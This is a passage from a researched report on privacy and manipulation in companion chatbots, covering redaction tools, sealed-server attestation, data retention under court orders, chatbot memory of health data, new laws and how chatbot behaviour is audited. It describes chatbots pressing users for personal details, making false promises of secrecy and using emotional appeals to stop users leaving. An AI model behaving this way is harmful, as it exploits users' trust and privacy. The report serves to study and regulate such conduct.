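The panel would not have appeared for the woman's message about her antidepressants, because the message contains none of the six kinds of detail that trigger it. Someone logged in under her own name has already identified herself, so hiding names in her messages would protect her husband more than her.

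One of the students described typing long "brain dumps" to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be hard to tell a close friend. Such a message may contain no names or numbers, and removing the fears would leave nothing to send. Casper, a tool that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite as earlier work, also warns users about sensitive topics. A warning could make someone reconsider, but they would still have to either send the message or keep silent.

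Some users of companion apps hide identifying details. Of the 15 people whom Chiu and Foote interviewed, four used fake names, four withheld photos and one signed up with a separate email address. Many still talked freely about their health, families and finances. One said of ordinary text, "It's not like that can really be traced back to me."

That confidence is partly misplaced, given how much a model can infer from ordinary text. A fake name is still useful if the data leaks, because a stranger would have to work to identify the user. It does less to stop the company from identifying a user who pays by card.

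The interviewees disclosed more as the companion came to seem human and remembered what they had told it, and one said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Several said they were more cautious with ChatGPT. Chiu and Foote relied on people's own accounts and recruited partly from a forum for Replika enthusiasts, so they may have missed people who had a bad experience and left. Still, their interviews suggest that knowing about a risk does not prevent disclosure. Many of these users knew that the company could keep what they wrote, and they continued to confide in the companion while protecting their names.

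### Whether a warning makes people trust the chatbot more

A warning could backfire. If a friend says "be careful what you tell me", most people trust that friend more, because the advice seems to go against the friend's interest. A companion chatbot that gave the same warning might also gain trust, and users might assume anything it did not warn them about was safe.

There is some evidence for the second effect. One student in the panel study opted out of training and turned off memory, then stopped hiding details altogether. He reasoned that the company had promised not to train on his chats and would lose a lot of money if it broke the promise. But the opt-out covered only training, so it did not stop the company from storing the messages or handing them over under a court order. Another student said she would opt out, but decided to go on sharing after she read the description of the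 setting, which matched ChatGPT's own wording. In Chiu and Foote's interviews, one user had studied the privacy rules "from day one" and felt comfortable as a result.

Older research suggests the same. In experiments published in 2013, Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people with more control over whether their information was released disclosed more sensitive information, even when others were more likely to see and use it. A redaction panel and privacy switches also give people a sense of control, so they may have the same effect.

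The unprotected bank details do not clearly show that students relied on the panel to catch everything, although Hadi Nezhad and colleagues lean towards that reading. The same students had protected almost nothing in the first session, when there was no panel, so the panel did not make them less careful with such details than before.

There is no sign that the students generally trusted chatbot companies more after the study. Three expressed distrust of them in the survey beforehand and four did afterwards, though a difference of one means little among ten people answering open questions. The student who had trusted the company's promise was one of the four, if the two papers number their participants in the same way.

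The persuasion experiments described earlier also suggest that a blunt notice can make people warier, though not always enough to protect them.

None of these studies tested the objection directly, because the warnings came from a panel or a notice and not from a character the user was fond of. A direct test would recruit people who had used a companion for several weeks. Some would get a warning in the companion's voice, others would get the same words in a plain banner from the app, and the rest would get no warning. Researchers would then measure how much people trusted the companion and what they told it over the following days. If the companion's warning led to more disclosure than the banner did, companies would have a good reason not to deliver privacy notices through the character.

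## On-device processing and deletion by the user

A warning protects people only if they act on it. The first two safeguards that Jiang and colleagues proposed for their pausing chatbot depend less on what the user does. On-device processing keeps a message from reaching the company, and deletion removes a message the company has already received. Companies already offer versions of both, but a US lawsuit showed in 2025 how easily deletion can fail.

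### Three places to process a message

| | Model on the device | Sealed server | Ordinary cloud service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model runs | The user's phone or computer | Isolated hardware in a data centre | The company's normal servers |
| Who can read the message | Anyone who can unlock the device | The same people but, by design, nobody at the company | The same people, plus authorised staff and contractors |
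| What the user has to trust | The app and the device | The app, the device, the chip makers and whoever inspects the server's software | The company's policies and its ability to follow them |
| Main drawback | A weaker model | Often no chat history | The company holds a readable record |

Outsiders can't check whether a company that runs an ordinary cloud service keeps its privacy promises, even if it intends to. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of its sealed servers, gives examples of how a company could break these promises by accident. A software update might start logging messages, or an administrator might copy them while backing up a failing server.

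### What fits on a phone

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns during training. In June 2026 Apple described two new models that run on its devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. A phone's working memory can't hold all of the larger model, so most of its parameters stay in storage and it uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The larger model also needs Apple's most capable chips. Apple's servers handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning.

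Local models are improving. In Apple's own tests, graders preferred the text replies of its 3-billion-parameter phone model to those of the model's 2025 predecessor in 45.6% of comparisons, and preferred the predecessor's in 23.3%. Apple's main server model beat its predecessor by a wider margin, 64.7% to 8.7%. Apple did not publish a direct comparison between the phone and server models, so these figures don't show how far apart they are in quality.

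The graders assessed qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They did not assess how well a model supports someone in distress. A small model can probably offer simple sympathy, such as "That sounds hard." But the woman who stopped taking her antidepressants might also ask whether stopping suddenly is dangerous, and a weaker model is more likely to answer incorrectly. She could therefore get worse medical advice under the most private arrangement.

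### How a sealed server proves what it runs

A sealed server handles messages inside an enclave, an area of its hardware that even the server's administrators are not supposed to be able to look into. The message has to be readable there, because no current method lets a large model work on encrypted text at a practical speed. Before sending anything, the phone therefore needs evidence of what software is running in the enclave. The process that supplies this evidence is called remote attestation. In Apple's system, it works roughly like this:

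1. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log that it cannot secretly edit. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the software, and any change to the software produces a different code.
2. The phone asks for available servers and receives a small selection. Each server provides a public key, which the phone can use to encrypt a message for it, and a signed statement of its software's fingerprint.
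3. The phone checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint is in the log. If either check fails, it does not send the message.
4. The phone encrypts the message so that only the servers that passed can open it. The key for opening it cannot leave the server's security chip, so an impostor that copied a genuine server's statement still couldn't read the message.
5. An outside company relays the encrypted message, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
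6. The server decrypts the message, runs the model, returns the reply and deletes the data.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) describe a similar exchange with an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. They also protect each message with a number that works only once, so an attacker can't record a message and send it again later.

A matching fingerprint shows which software is running, but someone still has to read that software to find out what it does. Apple publishes the software for researchers, but may wait up to 90 days after logging the fingerprint. A phone could therefore accept a version that no outsider had yet inspected, although Apple could not later deny having used it.

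Google's Private AI Compute uses a longer chain. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* for the security firm NCC Group, which Google paid. The phone has a fixed public key for Google's front-end server, and an internal Google service keeps the matching private key. That service decrypts data for the front-end server only if the server has a token. Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

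Google's own systems check the attestation evidence, whereas in Apple's design the phone checks it. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that "Google, as a whole organization" could still decide to expose their data. Google told them it planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence, and its technical brief also describes deeper independent verification as a future step.

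Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, it encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device, and people with the skills can check the code it runs. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes Marlinspike on his plan to bring Confer's technology to Meta AI while keeping Confer independent.

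Meta announced its own sealed mode, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, regard it as the first mass-market chatbot designed so that its provider cannot read the conversations. By contrast, Meta uses conversations with its ordinary assistant to target advertisements.

### What the operator can still learn

The relay has the user's internet address but can't read the message, and the operator receives the message but not the address. This separation fails if the two companies pool their records. Christakis and Swire report that NCC Group identified this risk in an assessment of Meta's system.

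The operator also needs some information to run the service. For example, Apple's routing equipment can see which model a request is for. A paid service needs more. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, explains that the AI service Venice has to check each customer's access key, count how much text the model processes and route the request to another provider. Bednar argues that the whole path needs attestation, not just the machine that runs the model.

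Such records could be revealing even without the text of the messages. For example, billing data could show that someone exchanges long messages with a companion app at three every morning, which suggests that something is wrong.

A user can also send information out of the enclave without thinking about it. When Meta AI searches the web, the search terms leave the enclave. Meta says it does not link them to the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. Reporting a bad reply also sends that exchange to Meta for review.

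To protect privacy, Incognito Chat does not keep a conversation after the user leaves it, so someone using it as a companion would have to explain last month's quarrel again. Christakis and Swire suggest that users could save sessions on their own devices, but anyone who can unlock the device might read them. Keeping conversations private also makes it harder to audit how a chatbot treats people.

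### What outside researchers have found

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on Anderson and colleagues' review of Google's system. The flaw most relevant to privacy was in the relay that hides users' addresses. An attacker who compared when messages entered and left the relay might in some conditions identify a particular user. The reviewers considered this hard to exploit, and Google argued that traffic from many other users would hide the pattern. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform on which parts of the system run.

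Meta's system had more serious problems before launch. According to Christakis and Swire, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe. One could have let the software that manages a server's virtual machines read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before using the system. Outside reviews are worth having because they can find such flaws, but they cover only the version and components they examine.

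Flaws in the chips are harder to fix. Christakis and Swire point to TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers broke into enclaves by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it can't be done remotely, but a data centre's operator could do it. Apple tries to guard against such attacks by taking detailed images of its servers' components before sealing the servers, and by preventing anyone from routing a particular user's messages to a compromised machine.

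Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, argues that the list of known flaws in this kind of hardware grows every year and that attestation does not yet work at scale. Its author supports the technology and praises Apple's version for going further than earlier ones.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system's most demanding requests would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple still controls the software and keeps a ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak users' data, hardware from at least two independent vendors has to verify the software, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to expose the data. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

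No current design removes the need to trust whoever makes the chips. Anderson and colleagues explain that a manufacturer could always add a hidden channel for copying data out. Computing on encrypted data would prevent this, but modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

The operator can also change its policy. In 2024, Trail of Bits asked in *PCC* whether Apple would one day use its sealed servers to train models. Apple now says that it does not train its models on users' private data or interactions. A government might also force a change. In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, Barczentewicz warns that a company that can't read past conversations could still be ordered to weaken the protection for future ones, and argues that technical protection probably won't last without legal protection.

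### The order to keep deleted conversations

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. For more than four months in 2025, a court order stopped OpenAI from doing this.

The order came from a copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers argued that people were using ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and that deleted conversations might contain evidence of it. At a January 2025 hearing, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang suggested that users who heard about the case might delete such conversations, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* (2025). If so, the remaining conversations would make infringement look rarer than it was.

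On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The aim was to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Willison (2025) noted that the order also covered temporary chats, which users had chosen because OpenAI would not keep them for long.

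OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out who was affected:

| Covered | Not covered |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Developers using OpenAI's models through its ordinary interface | Business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data |

OpenAI called the demand speculative and overreaching, and appealed. It kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

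The publishers' concern was reasonable, since a company can't produce evidence it has erased. But the order applied to everyone on the covered plans, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. A woman who deleted a conversation about her marriage could not have known that it would be kept because of a newspaper's copyright claim.

In October, the two sides agreed to end the duty as of 26 September. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) left two exceptions. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, most of which appear to publish news.

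OpenAI said later that month that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025. The order came in May, but conversations that users had deleted in the previous 30 days were presumably still on OpenAI's servers.

The publishers also wanted conversations that nobody had deleted. In December 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations (Christakis, 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*). These came from a sample covering December 2022 to November 2024, so they were not the chats OpenAI had set aside under the preservation order. Within three months, the demand had grown by another 108 million conversations with identifying details removed.

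OpenAI never stored some customers' data, so it had nothing of theirs to preserve under the order. Not keeping a conversation therefore protects users better than promising to delete it, because such promises usually have an exception for legal duties.

### What "delete" may leave behind

| What may remain | Why it can outlast the conversation | What can be done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backups and legal copies | Companies erase backups on a schedule, and courts can stop them | Set short deadlines, destroy encryption keys, or store nothing |
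| Memory entries | The chatbot keeps them separately from the chat | Delete them separately or turn memory off |
| Inferred profiles | A guess about the user can be stored as a new record | Require companies to erase guesses along with their source |
| Copies held by others | Reviewers, outside apps and buyers may have their own | Share fewer copies and require recipients to delete theirs |
| A trained model's weights | Training has already changed the model | Opt out beforehand, or retrain the model without the data |

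If a company encrypts a user's data and every backup with one key, it can quickly make all the copies unreadable by destroying that key. Apple's sealed servers do something similar by discarding their storage keys at every restart. Destroying a key doesn't help if someone has already copied the data in readable form.

Inferred profiles are difficult to remove because users may not know they exist. Character.AI, for example, gives risk scores to flagged users. A user can delete the conversation that led to her score, but she can't ask the company to remove the score unless she knows about it. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company what personal data it holds about them, which can include inferences, and in many cases demand that the company erase it.

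When a company erases someone's data, the GDPR also requires it to tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The notice should reach a contractor, but not a friend who took a screenshot or a thief who copied a database.

Conversations are hardest to delete from a model's weights, the parameters it learns in training, because weights don't store each conversation as a separate record. Retraining the model without a conversation would remove it, but a company is unlikely to do that for a single user. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", methods for removing the effect of particular data without retraining from scratch, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains.

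Opting out before training is much more reliable, but users have to know to do it. Every major provider now trains on consumers' chats by default, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One deleted message probably has little effect on a large model, but an unusual or often repeated passage is more likely to reappear in its output.

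### Health information in ChatGPT's memory

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), Zaman and Hoque examined how much health information ends up in memory. They analysed ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in four countries, apparently the same users Zaman and Garimella studied. Software had first removed names, locations and similar details.

The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to read each conversation. They ran it offline because the data was sensitive, and their computing cluster could not hold a larger model. The model put any health information into one of seven categories and scored the privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Two researchers checked 200 cases and judged the model right in 94% of them. The model then rated the saved memory entries in the same way.

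| | Conversations | Memory entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number analysed | 179,057 | 7,051, from 766 users |
| Share with health information | 21% | 41% |
| Share with high or extreme risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16% | 4% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8% | 5% |
| Age, gender or job given as context, as a share of health disclosures | About 40% | 62% |

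ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the memory entries without an explicit request. The researchers looked for requests by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. They could have missed requests worded differently, but Dash and colleagues found almost the same share, 96%, in a different group of users.

The 41% figure is less reliable. The model scored 82% of memory entries as no risk, a score mainly for entries without personal health data, so only 18% scored higher. Most of the gap between 41% and 18% may come from entries that gave someone's age or job, which the model could have labelled as health information even when they mentioned no illness.

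The figure for conversations could also be too high. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise, so it probably counted some questions about a sick child as the parent's own illness. Removing names and places beforehand, however, would have lowered the risk scores by hiding some details that make a conversation identifiable.

Zaman and Hoque found the same high-risk share in conversations and memory, and symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller part of the health information in memory than in conversations. These results don't support their conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic information.

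Their examples better support the claim that memory can turn a passing problem into a lasting description. One entry, with identifying details replaced by the researchers, read "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". That entry could remain for years, even if the cough went away in a week. Another combined a person's age, work on a family farm and treatment for severe depression, so a reader would not have to piece them together from months of chats.

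The study covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026, OpenAI had made a summary the default, and users saw individual entries only if they switched back. Zaman and Hoque also found that data exports no longer seemed to include the entries. If so, users would find it harder to check what ChatGPT had kept, and researchers could not repeat this study with newly donated histories.

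Zaman and Hoque recommend showing a notice with an "undo" button whenever a chatbot saves health information, and letting users block whole categories, such as health or money, from memory. They also suggest a small model on the user's device could hide sensitive details before a message leaves it. They did not test these ideas. Experience with the redaction panel suggests that people would use a button that is easy to use, at least at first.

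### A private chatbot can still manipulate

On-device processing limits who receives a message but does not affect what the chatbot says. A companion app running entirely on a phone could still tell a user she was leaving too soon, and the small models in Zhan and colleagues' trial could already elicit personal data. A manipulative chatbot could also pass remote attestation, as long as its operator had logged the software accurately.

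Privacy might even make manipulation more effective. If a company truthfully tells users that nobody can read their conversations, they may confide more and become more attached to the chatbot. The company could then profit from subscriptions or purchases without seeing a message.

A malicious app could also run its model on the phone and upload the conversation later. A user could confirm that the model was local by turning off the internet connection and checking that the chatbot still worked, but the app could save the transcript and upload it once the phone was back online. The only firm protection is for the phone's operating system to deny the app any network access. That would also block web searches and backups, so many legitimate apps would request access too.

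Deleting a conversation doesn't undo the influence it has already had on the user. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, short conversations changed people's judgements, and the changes lasted after the conversations ended. If a chatbot had persuaded the woman that her husband would never understand, she could delete every message and still believe it. Deleting the messages would also remove the evidence that a friend, a doctor or a regulator would need to see how the chatbot had persuaded her.

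## Limits on what companion chatbots may say, and how they are audited

Several governments have begun to regulate chatbots' behaviour directly, because encrypting a conversation does not restrict what the chatbot says in it. Jiang and colleagues proposed two safeguards against manipulation, content guardrails and continuous audits, which also deal with behaviour.

A developer can train a guardrail into the model, write it into the system prompt, or run a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. That program can catch a forbidden sentence, such as a claim to be human, but it can easily miss a pattern across several replies. For example, "Can you tell me a bit more?" is harmless the first time a chatbot asks, but it becomes pressure if the user has already declined twice.

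### Who the laws protect

| Law | Who it protects | Main duties | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is artificial if people could be misled; have a suicide protocol | Injured users, through lawsuits | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Under-18s | Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour; limit time and memory; undergo audits | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Signed; main duties begin in July 2027 |
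| New York, companion law (2025) | All users | Have a suicide protocol; give regular notices that the chatbot is not human | State attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
| New York, law on minors (2026) | Under-18s, and adults whose age the operator has not checked | Offer none of 12 "unsafe" features | State attorney general | Signed; begins on 1 January 2027 |
| China, interim measures (2026) | Users of human-like AI services | Assess safety and report to regulators | Cyberspace regulators and other agencies | In force since 15 July 2026 |
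| European Union, AI Act (2024) | People in the EU | Avoid harmful manipulative techniques; disclose that the system is AI | Mainly national authorities | Ban since February 2025; disclosure duty since August 2026 |

### Laws that require a notice

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), mainly deals with suicide and users mistaking a chatbot for a person. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

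An earlier draft of the bill dealt with emotional design more directly. It covered rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, as on a slot machine, and efforts to increase engagement, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Both provisions were later removed. Amendments also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters after the changes, according to another analysis for the Legislature.

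New York's first companion law (New York Senate, 2025), passed as part of a larger bill, requires a notice at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and then at least every three hours. It covers only chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law does not restrict the questions about emotions. An operator could avoid the law by removing them, which might protect users' privacy but would also free the operator from the duty to have a suicide protocol.

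The EU similarly requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context.

These notices would have helped participants in the simulated romance scam, who thought their AI partner was human, but a real scammer would be very unlikely to provide one. The notices do much less for people who already know they are confiding in a chatbot, like the people Cao and colleagues interviewed.

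### Laws that restrict emotional pressure

New York's second law is the strictest on elicitation. The New York Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars chatbots from asking minors unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response. It also bars chatbots from making emotional appeals, flattering the user, suggesting that they have a personal relationship with the user, or encouraging the user to keep their conversations secret.

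New York's youth chatbot safety law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps. It exempts customer service and technical help chatbots, but generally only if they can't discuss anything else. Operators must use more than one method to check ages, and at least one method must either not require government identification or keep the user anonymous. An adult who skips the check gets the restricted version. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to comply, since the governor signed the bill in late October and it takes effect on 1 January.

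If a teenager describes feeling miserable and a chatbot replies, "That sounds hard. How long have you felt this way?", it is unclear whether the law would treat the question as a direct response or as going beyond one. An operator facing a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation might tell its chatbot never to ask such questions, which would prevent some manipulation but also some ordinary kindness.

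The memory rule has a similar drawback. A chatbot may not use anything personal that a minor told it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The law has no exception for safety, so if a girl says on Monday that she has stopped eating, the chatbot can't use that on Tuesday to ask whether she has eaten.

California's newer law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported. The version passed by the California Legislature (2026) requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 things to a child, including:

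- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to feel emotion
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- encouraging the child to hide their use of it

None of the 14 bans personal questions, but the law limits what the company can do with the answers. An operator may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child says to target advertisements, except for advertisements based on an interest expressed in the same session. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. A child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits.

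SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the new protections, so children in California may have fewer protections during that gap than they have now.

China first drafted its measures in response to "AI companion addiction", the term used in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The December 2025 draft would have barred providers from making dependence a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (August 2026), a commentary, lists users' emotional dependence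 among the increasingly prominent risks of these services.

China requires a provider to assess its service's safety and report to the provincial authority before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Besides protecting individuals, the rules aim to safeguard national security, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. Users may also want privacy from a state that supervises emotional conversations.

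The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers adults as well as children, but it is difficult to apply to ordinary emotional pressure. It applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A chatbot that persuades a lonely man to drain his savings could break the rule, but one that gets him to stay for three more messages or name his employer probably doesn't.

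None of these laws clearly covers the pauses that Jiang and colleagues tested. The pausing chatbot could follow every rule about what it says and still seem more caring because it waited six seconds. New York's attorney general could add such a design to the state's list of unsafe features, but only for minors.

### The federal inquiry and state lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC said its questions covered how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. Its resolution authorising the inquiry also covered how companies test for harm before and after release, so the answers could reveal internal audits that outsiders have never seen.

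The FTC's inquiry had produced no public findings by 23 June 2026, when *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) described the report as forthcoming. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Miller and Swift that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that relies on anecdotes. At least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026).

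States are also using older laws. In October 2026, eight sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Such suits can protect adults whom the newer laws don't cover, but usually only after the harm has happened.

### How an audit works

A rule against emotional pressure does little unless someone can check whether a chatbot follows it. Reading the system prompt helps, but the companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study may have learned some of their manipulative farewells in training. An auditor therefore also has to talk to the chatbot, or have a program do so.

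Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a companion app presses people for personal details.

1. The auditor invents a user, such as a 34-year-old nurse who wants help planning a weekend away. She will chat about the trip but won't name her employer.
2. A person, a script or another language model plays the nurse for perhaps 20 turns. A script sends every chatbot the same messages, which makes comparison easy, but it can't respond to an unexpected question. A model can, although it may not behave like a real nurse.
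3. A judge reads the transcript using a scoring guide that defines each fault and gives examples. One fault might be asking for the employer's name again after she has declined.
4. If the judge is a model, people score a sample of the same transcripts to see how often they agree with it.
5. The auditor repeats the test with different users, topics and wordings, then reports how often each fault occurred.

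Much of the auditing can be automated. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one model converse with the chatbot under test and another score the transcripts.

Experts can disagree about what counts as a fault in a chatbot's reply. In October 2025, OpenAI published tests of how ChatGPT handled sensitive conversations, including some with users who seemed emotionally reliant on it. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A model judge that matched one clinician perfectly would still disagree with others.

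### What published tests have found

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, tests for six kinds of manipulative behaviour with 660 prompts. One is "user retention", which includes fostering a false sense of friendship. Other models judged the replies of 14 models from five companies. Manipulative behaviour appeared in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. The large version of Llama 3 showed user retention in 97% of the relevant tests. Flattery and excessive agreement were much rarer, at 13% on average.

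DarkBench uses prompts written to bring out each behaviour, so a high score does not show that a chatbot would behave this way unprovoked. A user who asks for a friend, for example, invites a friendly answer. Each test was also a single message and reply, so it could not show whether a chatbot keeps pressing someone who has refused.

In 2025, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published INTIMA, a benchmark of companionship behaviour in chatbots. They derived 31 behaviours from what users wrote on Reddit about their relationships with chatbots, then wrote 368 prompts. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or doing neither. Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though the models differed markedly.

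INTIMA measures how a chatbot tends to respond, but not how its responses affect users. Whether that tendency is a fault depends on the user. A warm reply might comfort someone who has friends to call tomorrow, and a reminder that "I'm only an AI" might hurt someone who has just described a bereavement.

Companies' own tests can use real conversations, but outsiders can't easily check them. OpenAI reported that in its October 2025 tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. When experts compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o, they found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The second result is less impressive, though it uses a different baseline, and OpenAI defined good behaviour for both.

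All these scores are for models that newer ones have replaced, and none of the tests counted how often a chatbot asked for personal information. Kaneko and colleagues' simulation comes closer because it used newer models and measured how many of the users' messages revealed personal facts.

The number of manipulative messages may also be a poor guide to harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large 2026 study by Google DeepMind, found that the frequency of a model's manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it influenced people. In the farewell experiments, some tactics worked far better than others, so an audit should record which tactics a chatbot uses as well as how often.

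### Six behaviours an audit could measure

An audit aimed at elicitation could start with behaviour already seen in experiments or real products.

| Behaviour | What the test user does | What counts as a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnecessary personal question | Asks for help with an ordinary task | The chatbot asks for a detail that would not change its help |
| False promise of secrecy | Asks who else can see the conversation | The answer rules out access that the privacy policy allows |
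| Pressure after a refusal | Says "I'd rather not say" | The chatbot asks again, sulks or makes help depend on an answer |
| Pressure after a goodbye | Says they are leaving | The chatbot gives them an emotional reason to stay |
| False reason for asking | Mentions a problem, such as forgetting deadlines | The chatbot requests details for a service it can't provide |
| Unexpected use of a confidence | Reveals something in one session and starts another on a different subject | The chatbot brings it up without a good reason |

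It is hard to judge whether a chatbot needed to ask a personal question, because a question about a user's mood might be useful in a conversation about sleep. One solution is for the judge to imagine two different answers to the question. If the chatbot would give the same help either way, it probably did not need to ask.

The second is much easier, because the auditor can compare the chatbot's answer with a written policy. Such a test would have caught the promises Character.AI's characters made.

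An auditor should report the six results separately. A chatbot that never pressures people who say goodbye could still ask for their date of birth, and an average would hide the problem.

### How many conversations to test

If a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of missing it in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 2% of conversations, each test has a 98% chance of missing it. The chance that 149 tests all miss it is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. An auditor therefore needs 149 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, since 148 would fall slightly short.

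| Share of conversations with the fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The fault may still occur even if 149 tests find no cases of it. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would still find none about 22% of the time. In an app with a million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 faulty ones.

The calculation also assumes that the judge never misses a fault. If the judge catches only 80% of them, it will detect a fault that occurs in 2% of conversations in only 1.6% of them, and the auditor needs 186 tests. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the judge also wrongly flags 3% of faultless conversations, then in 1,000 conversations it would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 29, so someone would have to read the flagged transcripts before accusing the company of a fault.

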